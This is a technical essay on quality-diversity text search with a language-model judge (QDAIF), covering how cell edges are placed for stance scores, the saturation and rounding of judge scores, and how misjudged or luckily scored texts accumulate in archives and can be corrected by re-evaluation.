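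Human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge's scale. Bradley and colleagues' human QD score adds up the average quality rating for each category that readers find in a set of texts. They report it for their search methods but not for the uniform layout, so their evidence for custom edges is the QD scores and their own reading of the elites.

### Other ways to place the edges

Edges chosen by hand have to be chosen again for every new measure. Bradley and colleagues found this when they replaced the judge with an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. They compared each opinion with two reference phrases, one describing a positive opinion piece about vegetables and plant-based foods and the other a negative one. The stance score depended on which phrase was closer. They set edges at every hundredth from 0.40 to 0.60, except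 0.49 and 0.51. Eighteen of the 20 cells lie in the middle fifth of the scale, probably because the two phrases differ in only one word and most texts are about equally close to both. With the judge's custom edges, nearly all of those texts would have fallen into two cells.

Several methods set the edges by a rule instead. Suppose a search has produced 1,000 opinions, of which 600 score below 0.05, 100 between 0.05 and 0.95, and 300 above 0.95, spread evenly within each range. The table shows roughly how each method would distribute 20 cells.

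| Placement | Cells below 0.05 | Cells from 0.05 to 0.95 | Cells above 0.95 | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform edges | 1 | 18 | 1 | Steps in stance score |
| Custom edges | 7 | 6 | 7 | Nothing exactly |
| Equal steps in log-odds | 5 | 10 | 5 | The factor between the odds at neighbouring edges |
| Quantiles | 12 | 2 | 6 | The number of texts per cell |
| Voronoi cells, uniform samples | 1 | 18 | 1 | Steps in stance score |
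| Voronoi cells, observed scores | 4 | 13 | 3 | A compromise between width and number of texts |

#### Equal steps in log-odds

If the outermost edges stay at 0.005 and 0.995, the 18 inner cells are each 0.59 wide in log-odds. From the middle upwards, the edges are about 0.50, 0.64, 0.76, 0.85, 0.91, 0.95, 0.97, 0.984, 0.991 and 0.995. The odds of "positive" increase by a factor of 1.8 from one edge to the next.

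Spacing the edges equally in log-odds makes calibration errors easier to understand. A constant bias of 1 in log-odds moves a text by about 1.7 cells anywhere on the axis except at the ends. Overconfidence that doubles all log-odds has the same effect as halving the width of every cell. However, the steps are equal in strength of opinion only if clarity and strength rise in proportion across the whole scale.

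Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so someone also has to choose the outermost edges. If these are too close to the middle, the outer cells collect too many texts, and if they are too far out, the outer cells stay empty. In experiments with simulated robots, Janmohamed and Cully (*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, 2025) found that a grid with badly chosen limits can fail to capture the full range of solutions.

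#### Quantiles of observed scores

Quantile edges divide a sample of scored texts into groups of equal size. In the example, the program sorts the 1,000 scores and places an edge after every 50 texts. If a distortion changes the scores but preserves their order, the edges move with them and the texts stay in the same groups.

The disadvantage of quantile edges is that they depend on which stances the writing model produces most often. Twelve cells would go to texts below 0.05 because the model wrote many complaints, while all the texts between 0.05 and 0.95 would share two. If the aim is to show a range of opinion, this puts most of the cells where they are least useful. Quantiles also spread the sample evenly whether or not the judge is calibrated, which is another reason not to treat evenness as evidence of calibration. They also fail where many texts have exactly the same score, because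 no edge can separate them.

#### Sliding boundaries

Setting the edges at quantiles before the search begins requires a sample of texts, and the texts may change as the search proceeds. Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, recalculate the edges during the search. They evolved decks for the card game Hearthstone and placed them in a grid by the average and variance of their cards' mana cost. After every 100 new decks, the program ranked all the decks found so far on each feature and moved the edges to evenly spaced percentiles. The grid also grew from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20 cells during the search.

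The costs of a deck's cards are known without playing it, so Fontaine and colleagues could compare the decks their search produced with the distribution of all possible decks. The search oversampled some regions but covered most of the range. But all their experiments used sliding boundaries, so they don't measure the improvement over fixed edges.

Moving the edges in an opinion archive can remove texts from it. Suppose two elites score 0.60 and 0.75, with an edge between them at 0.70. If the edge later moves to 0.80 and no other edge separates them, they fall in the same cell, and the program discards the less fit. The same cell number also refers to different stances at different times, which makes a run's QD score hard to follow. And if the writing model drifts towards complaints, the edges move with it, so more of the archive's examples are complaints and the drift may get stronger. With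 an update every 100 texts, a QDAIF run of 2,000 iterations would move its edges about 20 times.

#### Centroidal Voronoi cells

Bradley and colleagues suggest a more advanced alternative, the method of Vassiliades and colleagues, which defines cells by their centres and puts each solution in the cell with the nearest centre. To place the centres, the program starts with random ones and draws a much larger number of random sample points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres are well spread out.

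The method was designed for archives with many features, where a grid becomes unmanageable. Dividing each of 20 features into two intervals gives more than a million cells, while Vassiliades and colleagues could use 5,000 cells for any number of features. The method adds little on a single axis. If the sample points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the centres of 20 cells settle near 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on, halfway between the uniform edges, which reproduces the uniform layout. Vassiliades and colleagues note that their algorithm behaves like ordinary MAP-Elites when there are few features.

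Only different sample points would change this. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) take the centres from a reference collection of texts, and their program adds a new centre when a text is far from all existing ones, up to a limit. With the 1,000 scores from the example as sample points, about four cells would lie below 0.05, thirteen in the middle and three above 0.95. The middle keeps more cells than with quantiles because the averaging step takes into account distance as well as the number of texts. Distance is measured in stance score, so differences near 0 and 1 again have little effect. Converting the scores to log-odds first would give different cells.

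The choice of reference texts also affects where the centres are placed. Vassiliades and colleagues warn that the centres have to represent behaviour that could really occur. A collection of newspaper columns might put the centres in the wrong places for a search that produces 50-token opinions.

An archive can also do without fixed cells. In the unstructured archives that Janmohamed and Cully describe, a new solution enters if it is at least a minimum distance from every stored one, and otherwise has to be fitter than its neighbours. Two nearby texts can therefore compete even where a cell edge would have separated them. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that hard assignment to cells can miss the continuous nature of the feature space. But the minimum distance plays the same role as cell width, and a distance of 0.05 in stance score treats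 everything above 0.95 as one neighbourhood, much as uniform cell 19 does.

#### Edges from human ratings

None of these rules accounts for how strong an opinion seems to a reader. One way to do so is to have people rate a sample of texts, for example from −5 for disgust to +5 for enthusiasm, and place each edge at the judge's score that corresponds to a chosen average rating. If texts with an average rating of +2 typically score 0.97, the edge for +2 goes at 0.97. If the chosen ratings are evenly spaced, the steps between edges are equal in perceived strength, even if the judge is poorly calibrated, as long as its scores rise with the ratings.

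Twenty cells would also require many ratings. On a scale from −5 to +5, each cell would be half a point wide. If the ratings of texts with the same stance score have a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating their average to within a quarter of a point, with 95% confidence, would take about 246 rated texts near each edge, or about 4,700 for all 19 edges. With five cells, each two points wide, an error of one point would be acceptable, so about 16 texts near each of the four edges would be enough. Fitting a smooth curve through all the ratings would reduce the number needed in both cases, but a new judge, prompt or topic would require repeating the work.

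## Saturation and the limits of numerical precision

Cell edges can separate two texts only if the texts have different scores. Stance scores crowd together near 0 and 1, so Bradley and colleagues put most of their custom edges there. Whether those edges reflect real differences of opinion depends on what causes the crowding. The logistic curve compresses both ends of the scale, a judge may be almost certain about every text, and the software may round its numbers.

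### How the curve compresses the ends

The slope of the logistic curve, *s*(1 − *s*), is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.005 at 0.995, so a small change in log-odds moves the score about fifty times less at 0.995 than at 0.5. For example, adding 0.25 to the log-odds raises a text's score from 0.500 to 0.562, but only from 0.9948 to 0.9959.

Small differences in score near 0 or 1 can correspond to large differences in log-odds. Scores of 0.990 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, but the odds of "positive" rise from 99 to 999. The same change in log-odds would raise a text's score from 0.50 to 0.91.

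The curve does not harm cell assignment if the edges allow for it, because assignment depends only on the order of scores and edges. It does affect any method that measures distances between scores. Novelty search, a comparison method in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, adds a text to its pool of examples if the text's average distance from the 15 nearest ones already there meets a threshold, which starts at 0.05. On the raw scale, texts at 0.990 and 0.999 would count as near duplicates. Bradley and colleagues therefore first stretched the scale so that every custom cell became 0.05 wide. This moves the two texts to 0.90 and 0.99, far enough apart for both to count as novel.

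### Curve, certainty and rounding

The table shows invented scores for a mild, a warm and a rapturous opinion. In each row, the scores cluster near 1 for a different reason.

| Cause | Mild | Warm | Rapturous | Log-odds recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve only | 0.9933 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 |
| Judge nearly certain of everything | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.9990 | 6.9, 7.0, 6.9 |
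| First row rounded to two decimals | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.6, infinite, infinite |

Converting to log-odds undoes the effect of the curve, but it doesn't help with the nearly certain judge, whose log-odds are almost the same for all three texts. Stretching the scale further would enlarge the remaining differences, but those differences may come from wording or chance rather than the strength of the opinion. Rounding has given the warm and rapturous texts the same value, so no later calculation can separate them.

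QDAIF's fitness scores look like a case of near-certainty. Bradley and colleagues found that human quality ratings rose with fitness overall, but not among the texts with the highest fitness. They print ten elites from two versions of QDAIF on the opinion task, with fitness between 0.993 and 0.999 and average reader ratings between 1.0 and 4.0 out of 5. The fitness scores span a wide range in log-odds, from 5 to at least 6.5, but they don't track the ratings. The text with the best rating has a fitness of 0.997, and the two with a fitness of 0.999 have average ratings of 2.5 and 2.0.

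Recalibration has the same limit. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested judges on choosing the best of several chatbot answers to the same prompt and measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each judge achieved. Always picking the best answer would score 100%. Across five judges, an order-preserving recalibration raised the overall correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average, but it hardly changed the share of the possible improvement, which fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

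When a judge gives two texts equal scores, it can be hard to tell whether it cannot distinguish them or its output format hides the difference. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, and two answers to the same prompt received equal ratings in 66.5% of comparisons. He then had GPT-5 compare answers directly. Among 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed, it chose one answer 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases. GPT-5 could often distinguish answers it had rated equally, so the ratings had lost much of the information.

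A finer rating scale does not necessarily reduce ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most probable rating with the average of all ratings weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied in 17% of answer pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. Among the pairs that tied on the 9-point scale, the weighted average favoured the answer people preferred 72% of the time.

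Wang and colleagues prove in *TrustJudge* that two probability distributions over ratings can have the same most probable rating but different averages. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and gives another a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Averaging can also hide a difference, since a 100% probability of a 4 has the same average as an even split between 3 and 5.

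With two labels, the stance score uses the label probabilities, so it doesn't lose information by choosing a single rating. It can still lose information if the software rounds its inputs.

### Steps of 0.25 in QDAIF's log-odds

QDAIF's fitness scores come from the same judge as its stance scores, so we can use them as a second test of whether the log-odds move in steps of 0.25. The table includes printed fitness and stance scores.

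| Log-odds | Logistic function | Printed score |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.26894 | 0.269 |
| −0.75 | 0.32082 | 0.321 |
| −0.50 | 0.37754 | 0.378 |
| −0.25 | 0.43782 | 0.438 |
| 0.25 | 0.56218 | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.62246 | 0.622 |
| 0.75 | 0.67918 | 0.679 |
| 1.00 | 0.73106 | 0.731 |
| 1.25 | 0.77730 | 0.777 |
| 1.50 | 0.81757 | 0.818 |
| 1.75 | 0.85195 | 0.852 |
| 2.00 | 0.88080 | 0.881 |

The human study includes 60 texts from the comparison methods, across opinions, genres and endings. Their fitness scores take only 20 different values, and all 60 fit the pattern. The 25 scores between 0.05 and 0.95 provide the strongest evidence, because chance matches are rare in that range. Scores above 0.99 provide almost no evidence, because steps of 0.25 produce nearly every three-decimal number there.

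In the same study, the fitness for 20 other opinions came from the embedding model instead of the judge, which provides a control. None of these 20 scores, which include 0.719, 0.738, 0.904 and 0.923, fits the pattern. The steps therefore come from the judge's scores and not from how the tables were prepared.

Bradley and colleagues do not mention the steps, so their cause has to be inferred. The gaps between possible scores are equal in log-odds, so the rounding happened before the logistic function. Rounding the finished stance scores would have made the gaps equal in *s*.

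Low-precision arithmetic is a likely cause. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers doubles at each power of two, and it is 0.25 between 32 and 64. If the logits of both labels lay in that range, their difference would always be a multiple of 0.25. Float16, a more precise 16-bit format, has gaps of 0.25 only between 256 and 512. The paper's description of the judge doesn't specify a number format, so bfloat16 remains a hypothesis, and some other rounding of the logits would leave the same pattern.

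If this is right, adding a constant to every logit can make the stance scores coarser, though it should not affect them. Adding 40, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it can move the logits into a range with wider gaps between representable values.

Rounding can also move a text into a different cell. For example, if the exact logits are 38.12 for "positive" and 41.13 for "negative", the log-odds are −3.01 and the stance score is 0.047, which belongs in custom cell 6. Rounded to the nearest quarter, the logits become 38.00 and 41.25. The log-odds are then −3.25 and the score is 0.037, which belongs in cell 5. Rounding can change each logit by up to 0.125, so it can shift the log-odds by up to 0.25, which is more than the 0.23 width of custom cell 6 in log-odds.

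Rounding the finished score is a separate problem, and it is worst near 0 and 1. A score printed as 0.500 determines the log-odds to within about 0.002, but one printed as 0.999 could correspond to log-odds from about 6.5 to 7.6. Rounding to three decimals could also put a score in the wrong cell. Log-odds of 5.25 give 0.9948, which belongs in custom cell 18, but the rounded score of 0.995 belongs in cell 19. A program can avoid this by calculating the log-odds directly from the log-probabilities and storing them.

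### The scores each cell can receive

If all log-odds are multiples of 0.25, only 43 different scores are possible between 0.005 and 0.995. The next table sorts the possible scores into the lower cells of each layout, assuming that a score exactly on an edge belongs to the cell above it.

| Cell | Custom layout | Uniform layout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 and below | 0.047 and below |
| 1 | 0.005, 0.007, 0.009 | 0.060, 0.076, 0.095 |
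| 2 | 0.011, 0.014 | 0.119, 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.023, 0.029 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.269 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.321 |
| 7 | 0.060, 0.076, 0.095 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.119, 0.148, 0.182 | 0.438 |
| 9 | 0.223, 0.269, 0.321, 0.378, 0.438 | none |
| 10 | 0.500, 0.562, 0.622, 0.679, 0.731, 0.777 | 0.500 |

Cells 11 to 19 mirror cells 8 to 0. In the custom layout, cells 3, 5 and 6 and their mirror images, cells 16, 14 and 13, can each receive only one score. In the uniform layout, 13 of the 20 cells can each receive only one score. Uniform cell 5 covers scores from 0.25 to 0.30, but every text in it would score 0.269.

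A cell with one possible score can still hold a good text. One search by Bradley and colleagues, for stories ranging from those with a heroic spy to those with a heroic politician, filled every cell and reached a QD score of 19.6 out of 20. But a cell with one possible score will tend to receive fewer texts than a neighbour with two or three, even if opinions are spread evenly along the axis. Some of the unevenness in the number of texts per cell may therefore come from differences in the number of possible scores, rather than from the writing model or the judge's calibration.

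One prediction is that no text can enter uniform cell 9, which covers scores from 0.45 to 0.50. Log-odds of −0.25 give a score of 0.438, which is too low, and the next possible value, 0, gives 0.500, which belongs in cell 10.

This may explain the empty middle cell in Bradley and colleagues' uniform archive of opinions. An archive of 20 cells has two middle cells, 9 and 10. One of the printed elites comes from cell 10, so the empty cell was presumably cell 9, which the 0.25 steps rule out. If so, the elite in cell 10 must have a score of exactly 0.500, with both labels equally likely.

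The match is good evidence, but it's also possible that the writing model produced no opinion with a score between 0.45 and 0.50. That would be a little surprising if the search filled the cells on both sides, which are about equally wide in log-odds. The stories offer another test, because the same rounding should have left cell 9 empty there too. Bradley and colleagues mention no such gap in their uniform archive of stories, though they may not have thought it worth reporting.

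Several checks could settle the question:

- The complete logs of the runs should contain no score between 0.438 and 0.500, for opinions or for stories.
- If someone scored the same texts again with the judge running in 32-bit arithmetic, some should fall in cell 9.
- If texts are spread fairly evenly in log-odds, the numbers of texts in custom cells 13 to 18 should be roughly in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 1 : 2 : 3.

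If rounding made one cell of the uniform layout unreachable, the highest possible QD score would be 19 with uniform edges and 20 with custom edges, so up to one point of the custom layout's lead on opinions could come from rounding. On stories, the uniform layout scored higher despite the same disadvantage.

Coarse steps between scores do less harm when the cells are wide enough. A cell at least 0.25 wide in log-odds always contains at least one possible score, and one at least 0.5 wide always contains at least two. If the inner cells were all 0.59 wide, each would contain two or three. Landesberg's results also suggest that steps of this size do little damage to a ranking. With the judge's noise held constant, a continuous score achieved 57.6% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 54.9% for a score with 20 levels and 40.8% for one with 5. For QDAIF, the position of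 the 43 possible scores relative to the cell edges may therefore matter more than their number.

### Label probabilities in newer judges

More precise arithmetic would not help if the judge were nearly certain about every text. GPT-4 came close to that level of certainty on the tweets Ornstein and colleagues used, and Licht and colleagues found that ratings bunch similarly.

Landesberg tested whether such confidence is justified. He had a judge compare 490 pairs of answers, A and B, and used two methods to get the probability that A was better. He computed it from the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B", with the same formula as the stance score, and he also asked the judge to state it as a number. He then grouped the pairs by probability and counted how often A was the better answer according to the reference.

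| Probability that A is better | Label probabilities: average → observed | Number stated by the judge: average → observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.03 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.41 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.43 → 0.53 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.69 → 0.46 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.98 → 0.61 | 0.88 → 0.76 |

The label probabilities were strongly bimodal, with most below 0.2 or above 0.8. They differed from the observed frequencies by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 for the stated numbers. These averages give each group equal weight. Since most label probabilities were in the two outer groups, where the errors were larger than 0.27, their average error per pair was probably higher.

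If a judge's stance scores were distributed like this, uniform edges would put most texts in or near the end cells. A single temperature *T* would not correct the errors, because matching the observed frequencies would require dividing the log-odds by about 9 in the top group and by about 4 in the bottom one. The middle groups are also out of order, since A won more often at an average probability of 0.31 than at 0.69. These groups may be small enough for that to be chance, but if the reversal is real, no placement of edges could correct it.

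Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is often harder than recognising whether someone likes vegetables, so a sentiment judge's confidence may be more justified. The stated numbers would also make the ratings coarse again if the judge used only a few of them, as GPT-5 did on the 0–100 scale.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Label probabilities become more extreme when the judge explains its reasoning before answering. Wang, Zhang and Choi had four models judge pairs of answers, either immediately or after a brief explanation. For two of the models, they also report the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was smaller with reasoning in every comparison.

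The closest case to a two-label question is pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers. For two labels coded as 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*), so each spread can be converted into a stance score. The conversion is only approximate, because it treats every pair as having the average spread and assumes only two possible verdicts.

| Judge | Spread without reasoning | Equivalent score | Spread with reasoning | Equivalent score |
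|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.318 | 0.89 | 0.215 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.065 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.999996 |

GPT-4o's probabilities were already close to saturation without reasoning. Adding reasoning raised the log-odds equivalent of the average spread from about 5.5 to about 12.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. Suppose a judge could reason about a lukewarm opinion in ten equally likely ways, seven of which conclude that it is positive and three that it is negative. After each explanation, the judge assigns a probability of 0.999 to the label that explanation supports. The average probability of "positive" is 0.70, which reflects how mixed the opinion is. But a program that queries the judge once gets only one explanation, so the score is either 0.999 or 0.001. With custom edges, the text would land in cell 19 or cell 0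 instead of cell 10.

The loss of spread also made many judgments less accurate. When the judges rated answers one at a time on a 9-point scale, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the weighted average by 6.5 percentage points on one benchmark, averaged over the four models, but raised the accuracy of the most probable rating by only 1.4 points. One would expect this difference if the explanation mainly removed information from the less probable ratings. Landesberg similarly found that step-by-step reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts, even though the judge wrote about 45 times as many tokens.

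Reasoning did help the smaller models choose between two answers. Without an explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on one benchmark fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below guessing. Comparing two answers may be too hard for a small model to do in one step. An explanation helps less with an easier question, such as whether a short opinion is positive, but it can reduce the spread of the label probabilities just as much.

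QDAIF's judge avoids the problem because its prompt calls for the label immediately. A model that reasons first might label difficult texts more accurately, but its label probabilities would mostly reflect the conclusion it had already reached in its reasoning.

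## What misplaced texts do to the search

A wrong stance score affects only one entry in a list of scored texts, but in a quality-diversity search it also affects which other texts survive and which examples the writing model sees next.

### One misread story

For example, in one story from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a rich politician called Harry and a spy called Jean each try to find out what the other is up to. The judge scored the story between 0.95 and 0.96 for romance, which put it in cell 13. Both readers in the paper's human study called it neutral, so it belongs in one of the two wide middle cells.

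The story held cell 13 at the end of the run with a fitness of 0.996, so any real romance needed a higher fitness to replace it. In a different run, cell 13 held a story about a politician's wife who has an affair with his spy. Both readers called that one a romance, but its fitness was 0.986, so in a shared archive the program would have discarded it and kept the Harry and Jean story.

*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a search for ways a robot can walk. If a sensor misreads a four-legged gait as a three-legged one, that gait replaces the genuine three-legged gaits because it is faster. The misread solution has an advantage because it doesn't have to meet the requirement that makes the cell hard to fill.

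Once the misread story is in the archive, the program can also use it as an example for new texts. If the program draws three different elites at random from 20 full cells for each prompt, each elite appears in 15% of the prompts.

Versions of the Harry and Jean story, with the spy renamed Nora, also occupy cells 10 and 15 in the archive that Bradley and colleagues print from iteration 1,900. The two tables probably come from the same run, because their texts in cells 0 and 19 are identical. The tables don't show which version came first.

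These three versions add almost 3 points to a QD score that can't exceed 20. If all three belong in cell 10, only one would survive, and the score would fall by about 2. However, the misread versions may also have helped the search, because the story in cell 19, a real romance in which Harry and Nora are secretly in love, could be a descendant of one of them.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) measures this kind of inflation by re-evaluating finished archives, as *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* does, and calculating a corrected QD score. The loss is the relative drop from the original score, so an archive that falls from 19 points to 17 has a loss of about 11%. A language-model judge would give the same text the same score if asked the same question again, so the correction would have to come from people, another judge or different wordings of the question.

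### Why the search collects errors

The share of misplaced texts in an archive can be much larger than the judge's error rate. Suppose a search produces 2,000 texts and the judge misreads 2% of them, or 40. If these land evenly across the 20 cells, each cell receives two. The number of correctly placed texts varies far more from cell to cell, because the writing model produces some stances often and others rarely. The table assumes five cells of each kind and no difference in fitness between misread and correctly placed texts.

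| Correctly placed texts per cell | Misread texts per cell | Chance that the elite is misread |
|---|---|---|
| 370 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

On average, the judge would misread eight of the 20 elites. The error rate would be 2% in a random sample of the texts but 40% in the archive, with most of the errors in the cells that are hardest to fill. Those cells are the reason to use a quality-diversity search, since ordinary sampling already supplies the common stances.

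An empty cell also accepts a text of any fitness. In one QDAIF run, the most extreme horror cell still held a text with a fitness of 0.321 at the end. The text describes a spooky voice and a wild-eyed stranger but includes neither a spy nor a politician, and both readers gave it the lowest possible rating. The judge got its genre right, but if a text this weak can keep a cell for lack of competition, a high-fitness text that the judge misreads can easily keep one too.

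In crowded cells, the search instead favours texts whose fitness the judge overestimates. Suppose 100 texts compete for a cell, each with a true fitness of 0.95, and the judge's log-odds contain random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The winner is the text with the largest error in its favour. That error averages about 1.25, which raises the winner's fitness score to about 0.985. With 1,000 texts of the same true fitness, the winner would score about 0.990.

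Flageat and Cully call such winners lucky solutions. Only a luckier solution can replace one, so the recorded fitness keeps rising without real improvement. In one of their simulated walking tasks, a search that only generated random solutions had a higher corrected QD score than MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites improves existing solutions, so it evaluates many similar ones until some get lucky.

Flageat and Cully also cite earlier work showing that MAP-Elites favours solutions whose feature values vary between evaluations, because they can enter several cells. A text with a fixed score can enter only one cell, but if changing a name or a phrase changes the judge's score, near-identical versions of one story can fill several, as the versions of Harry's story did.

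### Rewording and narrow cells

In these experiments, a robot can get different results from the same controller because a sensor is noisy or the starting position changes. QDAIF's judge, however, should return nearly the same label probabilities every time it is given the same text and prompt, so asking again only repeats the error. Its scores are still noisy in the sense that they can change when someone rewords the question or the text without changing its meaning.

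Changing Jean to Nora moved the story from cell 13 to cell 15, so its log-odds changed by between 0.30 and 0.95. If scores vary across rewordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, two versions of a text would differ by 0.56 on average. One pair can't establish the typical noise, but it makes 0.5 a reasonable value to try.

Suppose a text's average log-odds over many wordings lie at the centre of a cell. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that a single wording puts the text in that cell is

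$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where *h* is half the cell's width in log-odds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Custom cell 6, from 0.04 to 0.05, is 0.234 wide, so *h* is 0.117. With σ = 0.5, the text stays in the cell about 18% of the time. Cell 9, from 0.20 to 0.50, is about six times as wide, and a text at its centre stays there about 83% of the time.

| Cell | Width in log-odds | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
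|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom cell 6 (0.04–0.05) | 0.23 | 36% | 18% | 9% |
| Custom cell 3 (0.015–0.02) | 0.29 | 44% | 23% | 12% |
| Inner cell with equal steps in log-odds | 0.59 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| Custom cell 7 (0.05–0.10) | 0.75 | 86% | 54% | 29% |
| Custom cell 9 (0.20–0.50) | 1.39 | 99% | 83% | 51% |

With σ = 0.5, a text from the centre of cell 6 lands in cell 7 about 37% of the time, twice as often as in its own cell. It lands in cell 5 about 20% of the time and in cell 4 about 15%. A reader might not notice any of these moves, since the text stays on the negative side, but each move affects the search by changing the fitness the text has to beat.

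Noise of this size would not explain why the Harry and Jean story reached cell 13. Its log-odds would have to fall from about 3 to below 1.39, more than three standard deviations, for the story to return to the middle cells. An error that large probably persists under most wordings of the question.

Larger changes to the prompt may have larger effects. On the genre task, readers agreed with 80% of the judge's labels when its prompt contained no example stories labeled with their genres. With two, four and eight examples, agreement was 50%, 67% and 57%, respectively. But each prompt guided a separate search, so readers saw different stories for each prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

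### Re-evaluating elites

Averaging a text's log-odds over several wordings reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of wordings. For a text at the centre of cell 6, four wordings would raise the chance of landing in the right cell from 18% to 36%, and 16 would raise it to 65%. Matching cell 9's 83% would take about 35 wordings.

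Scoring every new text this many times would be wasteful, since the program discards most of them, and it could also harm the search. Flageat and Cully tested a version of MAP-Elites that evaluates each new solution several times and averages the results. With the same total number of evaluations, it produced fewer solutions, and on two of the four robot tasks it was no better than ordinary MAP-Elites. They suggest that it rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones.

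Their alternative, Archive-sampling, admits new solutions after one evaluation and checks them later. In each generation, the program takes every solution out of the archive, evaluates it once more and updates its average fitness and feature values. It then returns each solution to the cell that matches its new average feature values. A solution that first scored well by chance loses its advantage as evaluations accumulate, and a misplaced one moves to another cell. Each cell also keeps a few runners-up so that it isn't empty when its elite moves.

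On the hardest task, controlling a four-legged robot in three dimensions, Archive-sampling and an extension of it outperformed all the other methods. On the other three tasks, an older method called Deep-Grid did best. Deep-Grid stores many solutions in each cell and lets a new one replace any of them, even a fitter one, so a solution can't stay long through luck alone. But Flageat and colleagues found that Deep-Grid performs poorly when the noise in a feature is large compared with the cells. A standard deviation of 0.5 is more than twice the width of QDAIF's cell 6, so Deep-Grid would be a poor choice there.

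Re-evaluating the whole archive takes many evaluations when it has thousands of cells. Flageat and colleagues therefore use 96 of every 128 evaluations for new solutions and 32 for elites chosen at random, with a preference for the best in each cell. This method matched the best competitor on every task except the four-legged robot, where it beat all of them. Adding the same step to a search that uses reinforcement learning improved its corrected QD score on all three tasks without additional evaluations.

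QDAIF's archives are small enough for either approach. If a quarter of 2,000 evaluations were reserved for checking elites, the search would produce 1,500 new texts and make 500 checks, or 25 per cell. Each check would use a different wording of the stance question, and the program would average the log-odds. A check takes less computation than a new text because it needs only the judge. QDAIF's software can already store up to 100 texts per cell, and one variant uses them to build its prompts. Bradley and colleagues suggest exploring this kind of storage for uncertain or subjective evaluations.

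Guo and colleagues use re-evaluation in a search for programs and stories. They re-evaluate 10% of the elites in each generation, store three evaluations per text and compare the median fitness. This protects against a lucky fitness score, but they don't explicitly model uncertainty in a text's position, which they leave to future work. They also don't test the search without re-evaluation, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

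None of these methods can correct an error the judge makes under every wording. If the judge always labels a story about mutual suspicion as a romance, more evaluations will only make the wrong position look more certain.

### How often readers agreed with the judge

Finding such persistent errors requires human readers. Bradley and colleagues' human study covers 28 runs, four of which used an embedding model instead of the judge. Two people read each of five texts per run, giving 280 annotations. The six readers were co-authors and colleagues.

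The judge's categories matched readers' labels 73% of the time overall, and 82% of the time where the two readers agreed. The 95% match on shared non-neutral labels excludes every text that either reader found neutral, so it leaves out most of the difficult cases.

The five texts usually came from cells 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19. Adding up the published labels for the 24 runs that used the judge gives a more detailed picture:

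| Cells | Labels | Neutral | Same side as the judge | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost filled cells | 96 | 11 | 85 | 0 |
| 6 and 13 | 96 | 40 | 52 | 4 |
| 9 | 48 | 37 | 6 | 5 |

Cells 6 and 13 cover scores of 0.04 to 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.96, yet 42% of the readers' labels there are neutral. The judge may not have been overconfident, because it had to choose between two labels while the readers could also choose neutral. It could be 95% sure that a text leans negative even if the text is mild. Of the 56 non-neutral labels in these cells, only 4 (7%) contradict the side the judge chose. With so few labels, that is close to the 4% to 5% expected from its scores.

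A mixture of neutral and one-sided labels in cells 6 and 13 is desirable for the archive, because these cells are supposed to lie between the middle and the ends. The share of neutral labels falls from 77% in cell 9 to 42% in cells 6 and 13 and 11% at the ends. The judge therefore separates three broad levels of stance strength fairly well on average, though it can still badly misplace individual texts.

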